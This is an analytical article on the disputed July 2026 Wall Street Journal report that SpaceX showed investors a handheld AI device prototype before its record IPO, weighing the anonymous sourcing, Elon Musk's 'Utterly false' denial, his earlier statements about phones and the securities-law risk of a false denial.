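# The disputed report that SpaceX showed investors a handheld AI device, July 2026

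## SpaceX, xAI and the June 2026 stock market listing

On July 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that SpaceX had shown some investors a prototype of a slim handheld AI device before the company's stock market listing in June. A prototype is an early version or mock-up of a product that may never be sold. An AI device is a gadget built mainly to give access to an AI assistant, unlike a smartphone that also runs AI apps. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, replied "Utterly false" on the social network X the same day. Reuters reported in *Musk denies WSJ report that SpaceX showed AI handset prototype before IPO* that he did not elaborate.

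### How a rocket company came to own an AI lab

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to launch rockets, and the company later began selling satellite internet to consumers through Starlink. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for prospective shareholders, reports that Starlink had about 9,600 satellites in orbit and 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026. Subscribers connect through a terminal that SpaceX develops itself, so the company already had some experience making hardware for people's homes.

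The AI came from xAI, which Musk started in 2023 and which makes Grok, the language models behind the chatbot of the same name. In March 2025 xAI took over X, formerly Twitter, through a share swap. SpaceX acquired xAI, including Grok and X, on February 2, 2026, paying in stock. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to the Reuters story republished by KSL, *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) has the same figures.

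The $1.25 trillion valuation calls for some caution because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, and no outside market set the price. A recent sale of shares by SpaceX insiders had valued the company at $800 billion, and xAI's last valuation, in November 2025, was $230 billion. The merger valued both companies higher.

Musk gave computing in space as his reason for the deal. SpaceX wants to put AI data centers in orbit, where sunlight is nearly continuous, and it told prospective shareholders it expected to start deploying them as early as 2028. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* was less flattering, describing xAI as a cash-burning company and noting that Musk had used Tesla in 2016 to buy SolarCity, a solar firm deep in debt.

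The accounts give some support to the worry about cash. In 2025 the connectivity division, which is mostly Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. The space division lost $0.7 billion and the AI division lost $6.4 billion, which left the whole company with an operating loss of $2.6 billion. AI also took $12.7 billion of the year's $20.7 billion in capital spending. (SpaceX recalculated its past results as if it had owned xAI all along, which is why a 2025 figure exists for a merger of 2026.)

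Before the February merger, a SpaceX device running xAI's software would have needed an agreement between two companies. Afterwards, one company owned the satellites, the AI models and the social network. This makes the Journal's story slightly more plausible in general terms, but many companies own all the parts for a device they never build.

### The listing

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. In the United States, the company must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. This legal document describes the company's business, accounts, risks and plans for the money raised. Executives then hold a roadshow, a series of meetings at which they present the company to large investors. Anyone can read and search the prospectus, but what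 executives say or show in a private meeting usually becomes public only when someone who knows about it talks to a reporter.

SpaceX published its IPO filing on May 20, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mega IPOs on the way* (2026). It launched the roadshow on June 4, according to its announcement, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026). By then it had named a price of $135 a share, whereas most companies start with a range and settle the price at the end. On June 11 the SEC declared the registration effective, and SpaceX confirmed the price and the size of the sale, 555,555,555 shares, in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day under the symbol SPCX.

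The sale raised $75 billion, more than double the $29.4 billion that the state oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The shares closed at about $161 on the first day, which valued the company at $2.1 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026).

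Fortune (2026) put SpaceX's valuation at the offer price at about $1.77 trillion, which is consistent with the share count. SpaceX expected to have 7,380,196,910 Class A shares and 5,695,668,265 Class B shares after the offering, a total of 13.08 billion shares worth $1.765 trillion at $135 each. The total includes 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk can vote but has not yet earned. Most of them vest only if the company reaches a series of market-value targets and also founds a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. At the offer price, Musk's restricted shares account for about $176 billion, a tenth of the valuation.

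The IPO price was also about 28% above the price in the February merger, although SpaceX's AI division was still losing billions. A person familiar with the merger had told Reuters to expect about $527 a share, which is equivalent to about $105 after SpaceX's five-for-one share split in May. News of a future consumer product would have interested buyers in the June sale. This gives SpaceX a plausible motive for showing a prototype but does not show whether it did.

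The public bought a little under 5% of SpaceX's shares. Class B shares carry ten votes each and Musk holds over 90% of them, so SpaceX expected him to have about 82% of the voting power after the offering. Musk, who denied the Journal report, is also chairman and chief technical officer, and so has the most say over what SpaceX builds.

### From $75 billion to $85.7 billion

Two different totals for the IPO are in circulation, and the difference comes almost entirely from an option that SpaceX gave its underwriters, the banks that sold the shares. The option let them buy up to 83,333,333 additional shares at the IPO price of $135 for 30 days. Most American listings include such an option, known as a greenshoe. The banks typically sell the extra shares at the start, then use the option to get the shares they owe if the price rises, or buy them in the market if it falls, which helps to support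 the price. SpaceX traded far above $135, which gave the banks a strong reason to use the option, and they bought all the additional shares.

| | Shares | Value at $135 | Received by SpaceX after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sale | 555,555,555 | $75.00 billion | about $74.4 billion |
| Underwriters' option | 83,333,333 | $11.25 billion | about $11.25 billion |
| Total | 638,888,888 | $86.25 billion | about $85.7 billion |

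The banks earned no commission on the option shares, so the roughly $0.6 billion in costs all came from the original sale. SpaceX had forecast in its June 3 prospectus that net proceeds would be $85.7 billion if the banks used the option in full.

SpaceX's June 15 press release, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), calls the $85.7 billion "gross proceeds", but the share price times the number of shares gives gross proceeds of $86.25 billion. On the August earnings call, the finance chief, Bret Johnsen, described the same $85.7 billion as net, according to SpaceX's transcript (2026), and the calculation supports him. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) reports that the total rose from $75 billion to $85.7 billion. This compares a figure before costs with a figure after them, which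 makes the underwriters' option look smaller than it was.

### The phone business as it stood on July 1

Before the Journal report, SpaceX supplied mobile phone coverage but did not make phones. Its Starlink Mobile service connects ordinary smartphones directly to satellites in places that cell towers do not reach. At the end of March 2026, the service ran on about 650 satellites, separate from the broadband network, and about 7.4 million devices used it each month across about 30 countries. It handled messages, light data and calls through apps such as WhatsApp. SpaceX planned to start launching more capable mobile satellites in 2027.

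In the United States, customers got the service through T-Mobile, one of the three big national carriers. T-Mobile's chief executive, Srini Gopalan, said customers were using it less than the company had expected, and mostly in national parks, according to *FT: SpaceX considering Starlink Direct-to-Consumer mobile service*, a post on the technology blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society.

A company needs its own radio spectrum to serve phones without relying on a carrier. SpaceX agreed to buy licenses from the telecommunications company EchoStar for about $17 billion in September 2025, and more for $2.6 billion that November. The purchases were not complete on July 1, although news stories often describe them as completed. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American airwaves, had approved the transfer on May 12, but other closing conditions remained, and SpaceX still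 described the transaction as pending in August. The price had also risen. SpaceX owed EchoStar cash plus 261,792,453 of its own shares, and the shares alone were worth about $35 billion at the IPO price.

In late June the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had told investors during the roadshow that the company was considering selling a Starlink mobile service directly to American consumers. The sources said SpaceX might also build a ground network for the service. Selling mobile service directly would put SpaceX in competition with its partner T-Mobile, as well as AT&T and Verizon. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and SpaceX did not immediately respond to the news agency's request for comment.

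Such a service would probably be hard to build. New Street Research, a telecoms research firm, estimated that SpaceX would have about 65 megahertz of spectrum, compared with roughly 1,020 for the American carriers combined. Its analyst David Barden thought that building a wireless network in saturated markets would be "incredibly hard", but that threatening to build one made sense as an opening position in negotiations with the carriers. If Barden was right, Shotwell's remarks to investors may have been partly meant for T-Mobile.

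Still, the Financial Times's leaked account of what SpaceX told investors before its listing was broadly accurate. IEEE ComSoc reported that on the August earnings call Shotwell described a plan for a consumer mobile service with small ground stations beside customers' Starlink dishes. That accuracy lends little support to the Journal report, because the two newspapers may have had different sources and a mobile service does not require a new phone. Starlink Mobile is designed to work with phones people already own.

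### Timeline, February to August 2026

Some coverage of the Journal report got the order of events wrong. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX showed investors an AI device before IPO; Musk denies it* (2026) calls the IPO "planned" in its opening but correctly dates the listing to June at the end. When the Journal published, SpaceX shares had been trading for 19 days and the offering had been closed for 16. Any investor who saw a prototype before the IPO could have weighed it in deciding whether to buy. The July report came too late to influence decisions in the offering, but its readers could trade the stock on the open market.

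- **February 2:** SpaceX acquires xAI, and with it Grok and X.
- **May 12:** The Federal Communications Commission approves the transfer of EchoStar's spectrum.
- **May 20:** SpaceX publishes its IPO filing.
- **June 3:** SpaceX files an amended prospectus with an expected price of $135 a share.
- **June 4:** The roadshow begins.
- **June 11:** The SEC declares the registration effective, and SpaceX confirms the price.
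- **June 12:** The shares start trading on the Nasdaq.
- **June 15:** The IPO closes, with the underwriters' option used in full.
- **June 23:** SpaceX (2026) prices its first public bond offering, worth $25 billion.
- **June 26:** Reuters relays the Financial Times report on Shotwell's remarks to roadshow investors.
- **July 1:** The Wall Street Journal publishes its report on the prototype, and Musk denies it the same day.
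- **August 4:** SpaceX reports quarterly results for the first time as a public company. The shares end the day's regular trading at $125.33, below the IPO price, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026).

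## What the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said

The Journal's article was headlined *SpaceX Showed Investors Prototype of Elon Musk's New AI Device*. Reuters summarized it the same day and called its unnamed sources "people familiar with the matter". The Journal described the object as a "handset-like device designed to reshape how humans interact with artificial intelligence", as quoted in MacRumors' *Elon Musk's SpaceX Showed Off Prototype AI Device* (2026).

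### Claim by claim

According to the Journal's sources, SpaceX showed the prototype to some investors and other stakeholders before the IPO. It was slimmer than an iPhone and had a "sleek design". It was meant to run SpaceX's own operating system instead of Apple's iOS or Google's Android, and to use AI technology from xAI and one of Qualcomm's Snapdragon mobile chips.

"Stakeholders" could include lenders, suppliers or business partners, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk categorically denies SpaceX is making an AI device* (2026) describes the audience as a small group of investors. The date of the showing is also vague. The Next Web's *SpaceX reportedly showed investors an AI device prototype* (2026) reports that SpaceX pitched the project "only weeks ago", which would fit the June roadshow, but "before the IPO" could also mean a private meeting months earlier.

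Most summaries attribute every detail to the same sources. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Investors Get Preview of Musk's AI Handset* is more careful and attributes the claims about the operating system and the xAI technology to only "some of the sources". The other sources may not have known these details, since a person can see how thin a device is but usually has to rely on the presenter to learn what is inside it. The wording doesn't imply that they disagreed.

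| Claim | Who made it | Could someone at the showing check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A handset-like prototype existed | People familiar with the matter | Yes |
| Some investors and other stakeholders saw it before the IPO | People familiar with the matter | Yes |
| It was slimmer than an iPhone | Possibly only some of the sources (PYMNTS's wording is ambiguous) | Yes |
| The design called for a proprietary operating system | Some of the sources | Hardly, since a custom screen can sit on top of Android |
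| It had AI technology from xAI | Some of the sources | Partly, if it answered questions |
| It would use a Snapdragon chip | People familiar with the matter | No, short of opening it |
| It drew on Musk's "everything app" idea | The Journal's sources | No, because this concerns the designers' intentions |

Reuters wrote in its summary that the device "was designed to run" on its own operating system and "would use" Snapdragon chips. Both phrases describe a design and leave open whether the object that investors saw had either one. MacRumors restated both as features of a working gadget.

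MacRumors also relays a broader claim that some SpaceX and Tesla investors were told Musk "has long envisioned" a device that would serve as a platform for technology from Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Investors could easily have heard this without seeing any hardware, so the claim adds little to the evidence for a prototype.

### The "everything app"

An everything app, or super app, combines services that usually need separate apps, and the usual model is China's WeChat. PYMNTS says that people in Asia use such apps to transfer money, order food, book trips and play games, and that Musk promoted the idea when he bought Twitter in 2022. His main step toward it so far is X Money, which offers spending and savings accounts and lets users pay rent, wire money or pay friends.

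An everything app can run on ordinary phones, as WeChat does, but on an iPhone it has to follow Apple's rules. According to PYMNTS, the Journal had reported in 2025 that Musk considered building a smartphone because Apple's control over the distribution of apps such as X frustrated him. On a device with its own operating system, the everything app could replace the home screen and the app store, and The Next Web points out that SpaceX would avoid the fees and restrictions of other companies' platforms.

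The claim is plausible, but it may not have come from anyone at SpaceX. Musk had talked publicly about the everything app for years, so an investor who saw a thin device running Grok could have made the connection alone.

### The caveats, and what was missing

According to Reuters, SpaceX told some investors that the project was at an early stage, the design was still changing and the company might never build the device. Rao (2026) also writes, in *Elon Musk denies reports of SpaceX building a handheld AI device*, that investors heard a launch was not guaranteed.

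These caveats make the account somewhat more believable. A careful company would give them to investors when describing an experiment, and a person inventing a story to excite the market would have little reason to include them. They also make the account hard to disprove, because the Journal's report could be entirely accurate even if SpaceX never sells such a device.

The closest summaries, by Reuters, MacRumors and PYMNTS, give no name, price, launch date or manufacturer for the device. They also don't mention a connection to Starlink satellites, although satellite service is the most obvious thing SpaceX could offer that other device makers could not.

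The largest gap in the Journal's account is the role of AI. Tom's Hardware notes that the Journal did not explain what xAI's technology would do or how it would work with the operating system. Campbell (2026) suggests in *Report suggests SpaceX is testing a handheld AI device* that the device could let people use xAI's models without a smartphone. That is a reasonable guess about its purpose, but a talking badge could serve that purpose as well as a pocket computer could.

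### What "people familiar with the matter" means

Ryan Chittum, a former Journal reporter, calls "people familiar with the matter" the newspaper's standard phrase. It identifies the kind of source but gives almost no indication of how close that source was to events. A Santa Clara University guide to news sourcing explains that such wording means people supplied the information, whereas a reporter working from emails or slides would normally refer to a copy of them. The Journal's story therefore seems to rest on what people remembered or had heard, without a photograph or investor presentation that the newspaper was willing to cite.

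The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* explains that journalists almost always know who their unnamed sources are, and that they should treat a tip from a stranger only as a starting point for finding sources they trust. The Journal's reporters very probably knew their sources' names and jobs and could judge whether those people had been in a position to see a prototype, but readers cannot check this themselves.

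The Journal's public account of its standards does little to clarify how directly its sources knew about the device. *WSJ promotes its standards and ethics* (Roush, 2021) reprints a memo from Dow Jones, the newspaper's parent company, that describes a standards team working with reporters throughout the reporting process. The memo sets no minimum number of unnamed sources and no rule about how directly they must know what they describe. "Familiar with the matter" could cover an investor who held the device or a banker who only heard about it.

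*Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025) explains that NPR, the American public radio network, strongly prefers named sources. The News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* advises readers to trust a source more when the journalist describes them in more detail, and to look for an explanation of the anonymity. The Journal's phrase gives little detail, because it reveals neither an employer nor a role. The reason for anonymity is easier to guess, because a company is unlikely to invite investors back if they talk to reporters about private meetings.

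Alan Murray, then executive editor of the Journal's website, described a "no-surprise rule" in Adweek's *WSJ's 'No Surprise' Rule on Negative Stories Tough to Enact Online*, under which reporters must contact a person or company before publishing something negative about them. A story about a prototype isn't plainly negative, so the rule may not have applied. Still, TechSpot writes that SpaceX and Qualcomm did not respond to requests for comment. If the requests came from the Journal, SpaceX passed up a chance to deny the story before it ran. I would not read much into that, since the company also did not immediately answer Reuters or PYMNTS afterwards.

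### How such testimony can go wrong

People who attended a private meeting are good witnesses to what they saw and heard there. If several of them separately described the same slim object, they would be unlikely to have made it up. They are much less reliable on who built the object, whether it worked and what the company meant to do with it.

A mock-up can pass for a working device. Designers often make models with no working parts to show size and shape, and a screen can play a recorded demonstration. The device was reportedly slimmer than an iPhone, but that is easy to achieve in a model that doesn't need to hold a battery.

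A witness can also mistake a supplier's concept for a company's own project. Chipmakers build sample devices to show customers what their chips can do, and Qualcomm's chips were being used in devices other than phones. Reuters notes that in June Microsoft unveiled a prototype AI badge for workers that uses Qualcomm's wearable chips. An investor who saw a Qualcomm sample running Grok might well have called it SpaceX's device. There is no evidence that this happened, but the Journal's description would fit it fairly well.

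The sources may also have had their own interests in the story. In 2007, the Columbia Journalism Review warned readers of business news that the agendas of people "close to" or "familiar with" a matter are hard to see. Anyone who had bought SpaceX shares could gain from news of a promising product. The caveats count against a financial motive, because a shareholder hoping to raise the share price would rather not stress that the product might never exist. A source with an interest in the company can also be telling the truth, and nearly everyone who could know about a private investor meeting has some such interest.

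Years of fake Musk phones may have made such mistakes easier, because someone who has often seen pictures of them may be quick to take an ambiguous object for one. In 2024 PolitiFact rated false a Facebook claim that Musk had announced a $299 Tesla phone, one of several fake products attributed to him on social media. The Gadgeteer's *Don't Call It a Phone* goes too far in describing the Journal's story as the same rumor with a new logo, since the fake phones came from concept art and made-up prices, while the Journal had sources its reporters could question.

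### Four separate propositions

Much of the argument about the report treats it as a single claim. It contains at least four, and each could fail in its own way:

- **An object existed.** This would be false if SpaceX showed only slides or computer-generated images.
- **SpaceX made it, or paid someone to make it.** This would be false if a supplier built the object to promote its own chips.
- **Investors saw it before the IPO.** This would be false if the object never left the company and the sources had only heard about it.
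- **SpaceX planned to sell a product based on it.** This would be false if the object was an experiment, or a prop to illustrate an idea.

The claims that SpaceX made a prototype and that investors saw one both require that a prototype existed. Apart from that, any combination of the claims could be true. SpaceX could have built a prototype and kept it from investors, or shown them someone else's. It could also have planned a product before it had anything to show. Reuters reported in February that SpaceX had plans for a mobile device connected to Starlink, which gives some separate support to the claim that SpaceX planned a product but none to the claim that investors saw a prototype.

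The Journal's sources did not describe a firm plan to sell anything, so most of their account could be true even if SpaceX had no such plan.

The whole account is also less likely than any one of its parts. Suppose a reader thinks it 80% likely that an object existed, 80% likely that SpaceX made it if it did, and 80% likely that investors saw it if both of those are true. The chance of all three is then only about 51%. (The numbers are purely illustrative, and one reliable eyewitness could raise all of them at once.)

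The Next Web suggests that the report conflicts with Musk's denial because either the sources were wrong or SpaceX was retreating from a project it had just pitched. But the sources could also have been right about the meeting and wrong about who made the device, or SpaceX could have shown a concept that it never intended to sell. The Gadgeteer allows for this last possibility and argues that the Journal and Musk could both be right. However, its argument depends on attributing to Musk the claim that the device was not a real product. He wrote only "Utterly false", which on a plain reading also denies that SpaceX showed investors the device.

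The Journal does not appear to have corrected, retracted or publicly defended the article. MacRumors' story was still online in mid-November with the Journal's claims intact and no note of a correction. The lack of a correction is only weak support for the report, because newspapers usually correct specific errors that someone has pointed out, and Musk did not specify any.

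## Musk's denial and his earlier statements about phones

Musk posted "Utterly false" at 2:31 p.m. New York time on Wednesday, July 1, about half an hour after the Journal published its article. Some coverage gives the wrong date for the article. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX AI Device Report as Starlink Strategy Questions Grow* (2026), for example, dates it July 2.

### When he posted it

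Time zones probably explain part of the confusion over dates. The Japanese news site GIGAZINE put the Journal's report at about 3:00 a.m. and Musk's post at 3:31 a.m. on July 2, Japan time. New York is 13 hours behind Japan in summer, so both appeared on the afternoon of July 1 in the United States. In India, Musk's post appeared at 12:01 a.m. on July 2.

Anyone can check the time of the denial, because X includes the time of posting in each post's ID number. In binary, the last 22 digits of the ID identify the machine that issued it and the post's place in that machine's sequence. The digits before them count the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. Dividing the ID by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder leaves only this count. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts it to milliseconds since the start of 1970, the usual starting point for computer clocks.

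The number of Musk's post is 2072387552787759304, which gives:

- 2,072,387,552,787,759,304 ÷ 4,194,304 = 494,095,695,683, without the remainder
- 494,095,695,683 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,782,930,670,340 milliseconds
- 1,782,930,670,340 milliseconds after the start of 1970 = 18:31:10 UTC on July 1, 2026, or 2:31:10 p.m. in New York

This matches GIGAZINE's time to the minute. The same method dates a post by Sawyer Merritt, an X user who passed on Musk's reply, to 2:43 p.m., twelve minutes later. *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX Secretly Showed Investors a Slimmer-Than-iPhone AI Device* (Saleem, 2026) had reported the denial by 3:54 p.m.

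An update to Campbell's article, stamped 4:20 p.m., describes the denial as coming in the minutes since the article went up, but Musk's post was almost two hours old by then. Campbell may have noticed it late. The half-hour gap between the Journal's report and the denial is less certain than the time of the denial, because GIGAZINE gives only an approximate time for the report.

The speed of the reply isn't much evidence either way, since Musk could have written a false denial as quickly as a true one. It does suggest that he was answering from what he already knew. He would know without checking whether he had approved a handheld device or presented one himself, but half an hour is very little time to find out whether a colleague or a banker had shown an investor a supplier's sample. The denial is therefore better evidence of what Musk knew than of everything that happened in SpaceX's investor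 meetings.

### What he denied

Musk's two-word reply gave no details, and its meaning depends on the post he was answering, which Rao describes as "now-deleted". The Gadgeteer says the post summarized the Journal's story. If the post claimed that SpaceX was about to launch a phone, Musk could truthfully have called that false without contradicting the Journal, whose sources described an early project that might never become a product.

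Still, most readers thought Musk was rejecting the Journal's story, and he probably was. Merritt presented the reply as Musk's response to "the new WSJ report", and so did the news outlets. Musk could have clarified in a second post if he had meant something narrower, but on the evening of July 1 SiliconANGLE found that SpaceX had said nothing publicly beyond his first post.

It's hard to tell which part of the story Musk was rejecting. There are at least four possibilities, with very different implications for the Journal's sources.

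The simplest reading of Musk's denial, and the most damaging to the Journal, is that the device never existed. Tom's Hardware goes further and concludes that SpaceX is still not developing any smartphone-like device. That doesn't quite follow, because the Journal reported that a particular prototype existed and was shown to investors, and both claims could be false while SpaceX engineers worked on a different device.

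Musk's "Utterly false" could mean only that nobody showed the device to investors. The Journal's headline was about the showing, so a denial of it would be true if SpaceX had built a prototype and kept it inside the company. Most people would find that wording misleading, because they would expect a company with a real prototype to say that it had not presented one to investors.

The Gadgeteer reconciles the two sides by suggesting that SpaceX had no plan to sell the device, but Musk would then have been denying something the Journal's sources had not said. This explanation is much more plausible if the deleted post announced a forthcoming product.

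Musk may have meant that only some of the details were wrong. Perhaps the device ran on Android or had another company's chip. "Utterly" would be a strange word for a story that was right about the main event and wrong about the chip. Musk did not always use the word. In late May he answered a report about SpaceX's target valuation with just "False", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk strikes down reports on SpaceX IPO rumors* (2026). But people often add "utterly" only for emphasis, so it is weak evidence of what he meant.

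The first reading is the most likely, given how people ordinarily use these words. The others are plausible only if a post is missing and its summary is distorted, or if the speaker chose his words badly, though neither is unusual on X.

Musk could also have had a reason to deny the story even if it was true. Saleem suggests that SpaceX would want to hide such a device from OpenAI, which is developing its own hardware and whose chief executive, Sam Altman, is an old adversary of Musk's. Tom's Hardware suggests that a chief executive would rather not admit to competing with Apple, Google and Samsung while the product is at an early stage and an IPO lies ahead. The IPO had already happened, so that part of the argument fails. The other motives are plausible, but they are weak evidence that his denial was false, because almost every company would want to hide an unfinished product from its rivals.

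### What he had said about phones since 2022

Musk's earlier statements are relevant to his denial because they show whether he had any interest in such a device and how he uses the word "phone".

In November 2022, soon after Musk bought Twitter, someone suggested that he make a smartphone if Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The companies had reportedly raised that possibility over Twitter's content moderation. Musk hoped it would not come to that, but wrote that "if there is no other choice, I will make an alternative phone" (Summers, 2024, *No, Elon Musk has not announced a Tesla mobile phone*). According to SiliconANGLE, most people took this for bluster.

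Musk sounded much less keen two years later. When a man at a town hall in Pennsylvania asked when the "X phone" would come out, he replied that he hoped not to have to make one because it was a lot of work, and added, "The idea of making a phone makes me want to die" (VERA Files, *FACT CHECK*, 2024). He also said that "if we have to make a phone, we will", but people often leave out this qualification when they repeat the line.

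That event took place on October 18, 2024. The Gadgeteer, writing in 2026, places it "last year", which would be 2025, but *Sorry, wrong number* (O'Rourke, 2024) had already quoted the remark in a fact-check published on November 21, 2024. VERA Files gives the October 18 date in an article from the following week.

In early November 2024 the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Musk about the rumors of a Tesla phone. "No, we're not doing a phone," Musk said. He thought Tesla was probably better placed than almost anyone to create a phone that was neither an Android nor an iPhone, but he didn't want to do it unless he had to. When Rogan asked what would force him to, he mentioned Apple and Google censoring apps or abusing their position as gatekeepers. He had set the same condition in 2022, and it resembles the motive in the Journal's account, that his own device would free him from other companies'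 software.

On Rogan's podcast in October 2025, Musk talked more about what phones would become than about whether he would make one. He predicted that "we're not going to have a phone in the traditional sense", only an "edge node for AI inference with some radios to connect", as quoted in TechRadar's *Is Starlink really making a phone?* An edge node is a machine at the user's end of a network, and inference means running an AI model that has already been trained. He was describing a device that would mostly be a terminal for AI, which would produce whatever the user wanted to see or do without separate apps.

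According to *Elon Musk Says 'Very Different' AI-First Phone Is 'Not Out Of The Question'* (Gairola, 2026), Musk expected apps and operating systems to disappear within five or six years, and perhaps the name "phone" too. This fits the Journal's "handset-like device" quite well, except that the Journal's sources described a proprietary operating system. The two accounts may differ only in wording, since any such device needs some basic software to run its screen and radios.

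Three months later he linked the idea to SpaceX. Sam D'Amico, the founder of Impulse Labs, posted on X that Meta and SpaceX should make phones, and Andrew Côté, another founder, replied that a Starlink phone would be "so sick". Musk joined in on January 30, 2026, writing that such a phone was "not out of the question at some point". He added that it would have little in common with today's phones and would be built purely to run neural networks with as much performance per watt as possible. Performance per watt is how much computing a chip does for the power it uses, which matters most in battery-powered devices. Tom's Hardware reports that Musk said this to Reuters, but Gairola's account shows that it was a casual reply on X, made before Reuters published its report the following week.

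### The February report and "We are not developing a phone"

Reuters reported in early February that SpaceX had plans for a Starlink phone, internet service direct to mobile devices, and a service for tracking objects in space. Saleem writes in *SpaceX Tipped To Launch Its Own Starlink Phone* that Reuters relied on three sources, and TechRadar quotes Reuters' claim that SpaceX "has had the mobile phone plans for years". SpaceX's application to register "Starlink Mobile" as a trademark was some public evidence of interest in mobile service, but a company can use such a name without making a handset.

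On February 5, Musk replied to a post that shared the Reuters article, writing, "We are not developing a phone." He also accused Reuters of misinformation, according to LatestLY's *'We Are Not Developing a Phone'*. International Business Times UK's *Is A Starlink Smartphone Coming?* (2026) calls the denial blunt but also cites his remark from six days earlier, which had left the possibility open.

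Musk's two posts are compatible because the January post was about what SpaceX might do one day, and the February post was about what it was doing then. TechRadar suggests this interpretation, and Saleem points out that the February denial did not rule out a later product. The denial also doesn't contradict everything Reuters reported, because a company can have plans for a phone for years without developing one.

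Musk's February denial is easier to test than his July one because it made a specific claim about what SpaceX was doing at the time. An active phone project at SpaceX on February 5 would show it to be wrong. In July, Musk called the Journal's report "utterly false" without identifying the claim he was rejecting, so disproving that denial would take much more evidence.

### Whether an AI device would count as a phone

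PhoneArena's *Elon Musk may be making a Starlink mobile device with satellite connectivity* interprets the February denial as covering phones but not other mobile devices. If that is right, SpaceX could have been working on a handheld AI device all along without contradicting Musk's statements about phones.

| Date | Musk's position | Does it leave room for a handheld AI device? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | He would make a phone if Apple and Google left him no choice | Yes, since nobody had asked about other devices |
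| October and November 2024 | He did not want to make a phone unless he had to | Yes, but it would involve much of the work he hoped to avoid |
| October 2025 | Phones will turn into terminals for AI | Yes, it describes such a device |
| January 30, 2026 | A very different kind of phone was possible "at some point" | Yes, as a future product |
| February 5, 2026 | SpaceX was not developing a phone | Only if the device was not a phone, or if work on it began later |
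| July 1, 2026 | "Utterly false" | Yes in general, but on a plain reading not for the prototype in the Journal's report |

Musk's own use of the word "phone" weakens PhoneArena's interpretation. In October 2025 he described the AI terminal as "what we'll call a phone", and on January 30 he answered a comment about a Starlink phone by describing a machine for running neural networks. Six days later he said that SpaceX was not developing a phone. It would be odd if he had by then narrowed the word to mean only a conventional smartphone. His denial most naturally means that SpaceX was not developing the AI device in early February either.

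Work could still have begun after the February denial. The roadshow started 17 weeks later, which is enough time to make a convincing model or put new software on a supplier's sample device, but very little time to design a phone with its own operating system from scratch. The Journal's sources said the project was at an early stage, so a quick prototype would fit their account. If the showing took place in January, when SpaceX was still a private company preparing for its listing, it would conflict much more directly with "We are not developing a phone", and Musk's defenders would have to argue that a prototype for investors does not amount to development.

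So a non-phone AI device is consistent with everything Musk said before July, if he meant "phone" narrowly or if work on the device started late. This is only weak support for the Journal's report, because his statements were so conditional that they would also fit a company with no device, and people who talk freely about future technology often never build it. The statements do show that Musk already had the idea the Journal described. An investor could have picked it up from the podcast, and SpaceX's engineers could have picked it up from Musk.

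### The legal risk of a false denial

A chief executive who knowingly denies a true story may be breaking the law. The main American rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A speaker violates the rule only if they knew the statement was untrue or, in most courts, were reckless about its truth.

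The rule applies to posts on social media. In 2018 the SEC sued Musk over a post claiming he had secured funding to take Tesla private. Musk and Tesla settled for $20 million each without admitting or denying the allegations, and in 2023 a jury found them not liable in a separate shareholder suit. Musk therefore knows that a short post can have legal consequences.

The leading case on corporate denials is *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. Combustion Engineering began talking to Basic about a merger in 1976. Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger negotiations, and then its board accepted an offer of $46 a share in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, arguing that the false statements had led them to sell too cheaply.

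Basic argued that merger talks are not material until the two sides agree on a price and a structure. The court rejected this, holding that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude for the company. Even an unlikely merger can be material, because it would end the company's separate existence. The court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Basic's own talks were material.

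An experimental gadget matters far less to SpaceX than a merger does to a small manufacturer. Suppose, using invented figures, that the device had a 10% chance of reaching the market and would then add $50 billion to the company's value. The expected gain would be $5 billion, or about 0.3% of SpaceX's valuation at the offer price. Judges look at all the circumstances instead of multiplying two numbers, but a court could well find that a project so early and so small relative to the rest of the company was not material, in which case even a false denial would not violate the rule. A plaintiff would reply that SpaceX had no reason to show investors a prototype unless it expected them to care.

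The law gave Musk a reason not to lie, and *Basic* also helps explain why he answered at all. A company with no duty to disclose a fact can lawfully stay silent or decline to comment. But the court recognized that if a company denies false rumors and declines to comment on true ones, its silence amounts to a confirmation. Musk had denied the Reuters report in February and the valuation report in May, so if he had ignored the Journal, some readers would have taken that as an admission.

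On balance, the legal risk makes the July denial somewhat more credible than the same words from someone who faced no such risk. It also makes the July denial more credible than the February one. Rule 10b-5 covers private companies' shares too, but far fewer people could trade SpaceX stock in February, whereas on July 1 Musk posted while the market was open. The vague wording weakens this effect, because a plaintiff would have to prove what "Utterly false" referred to before proving that it was untrue. The phrase is therefore legally safer than a specific denial, but also less informative.

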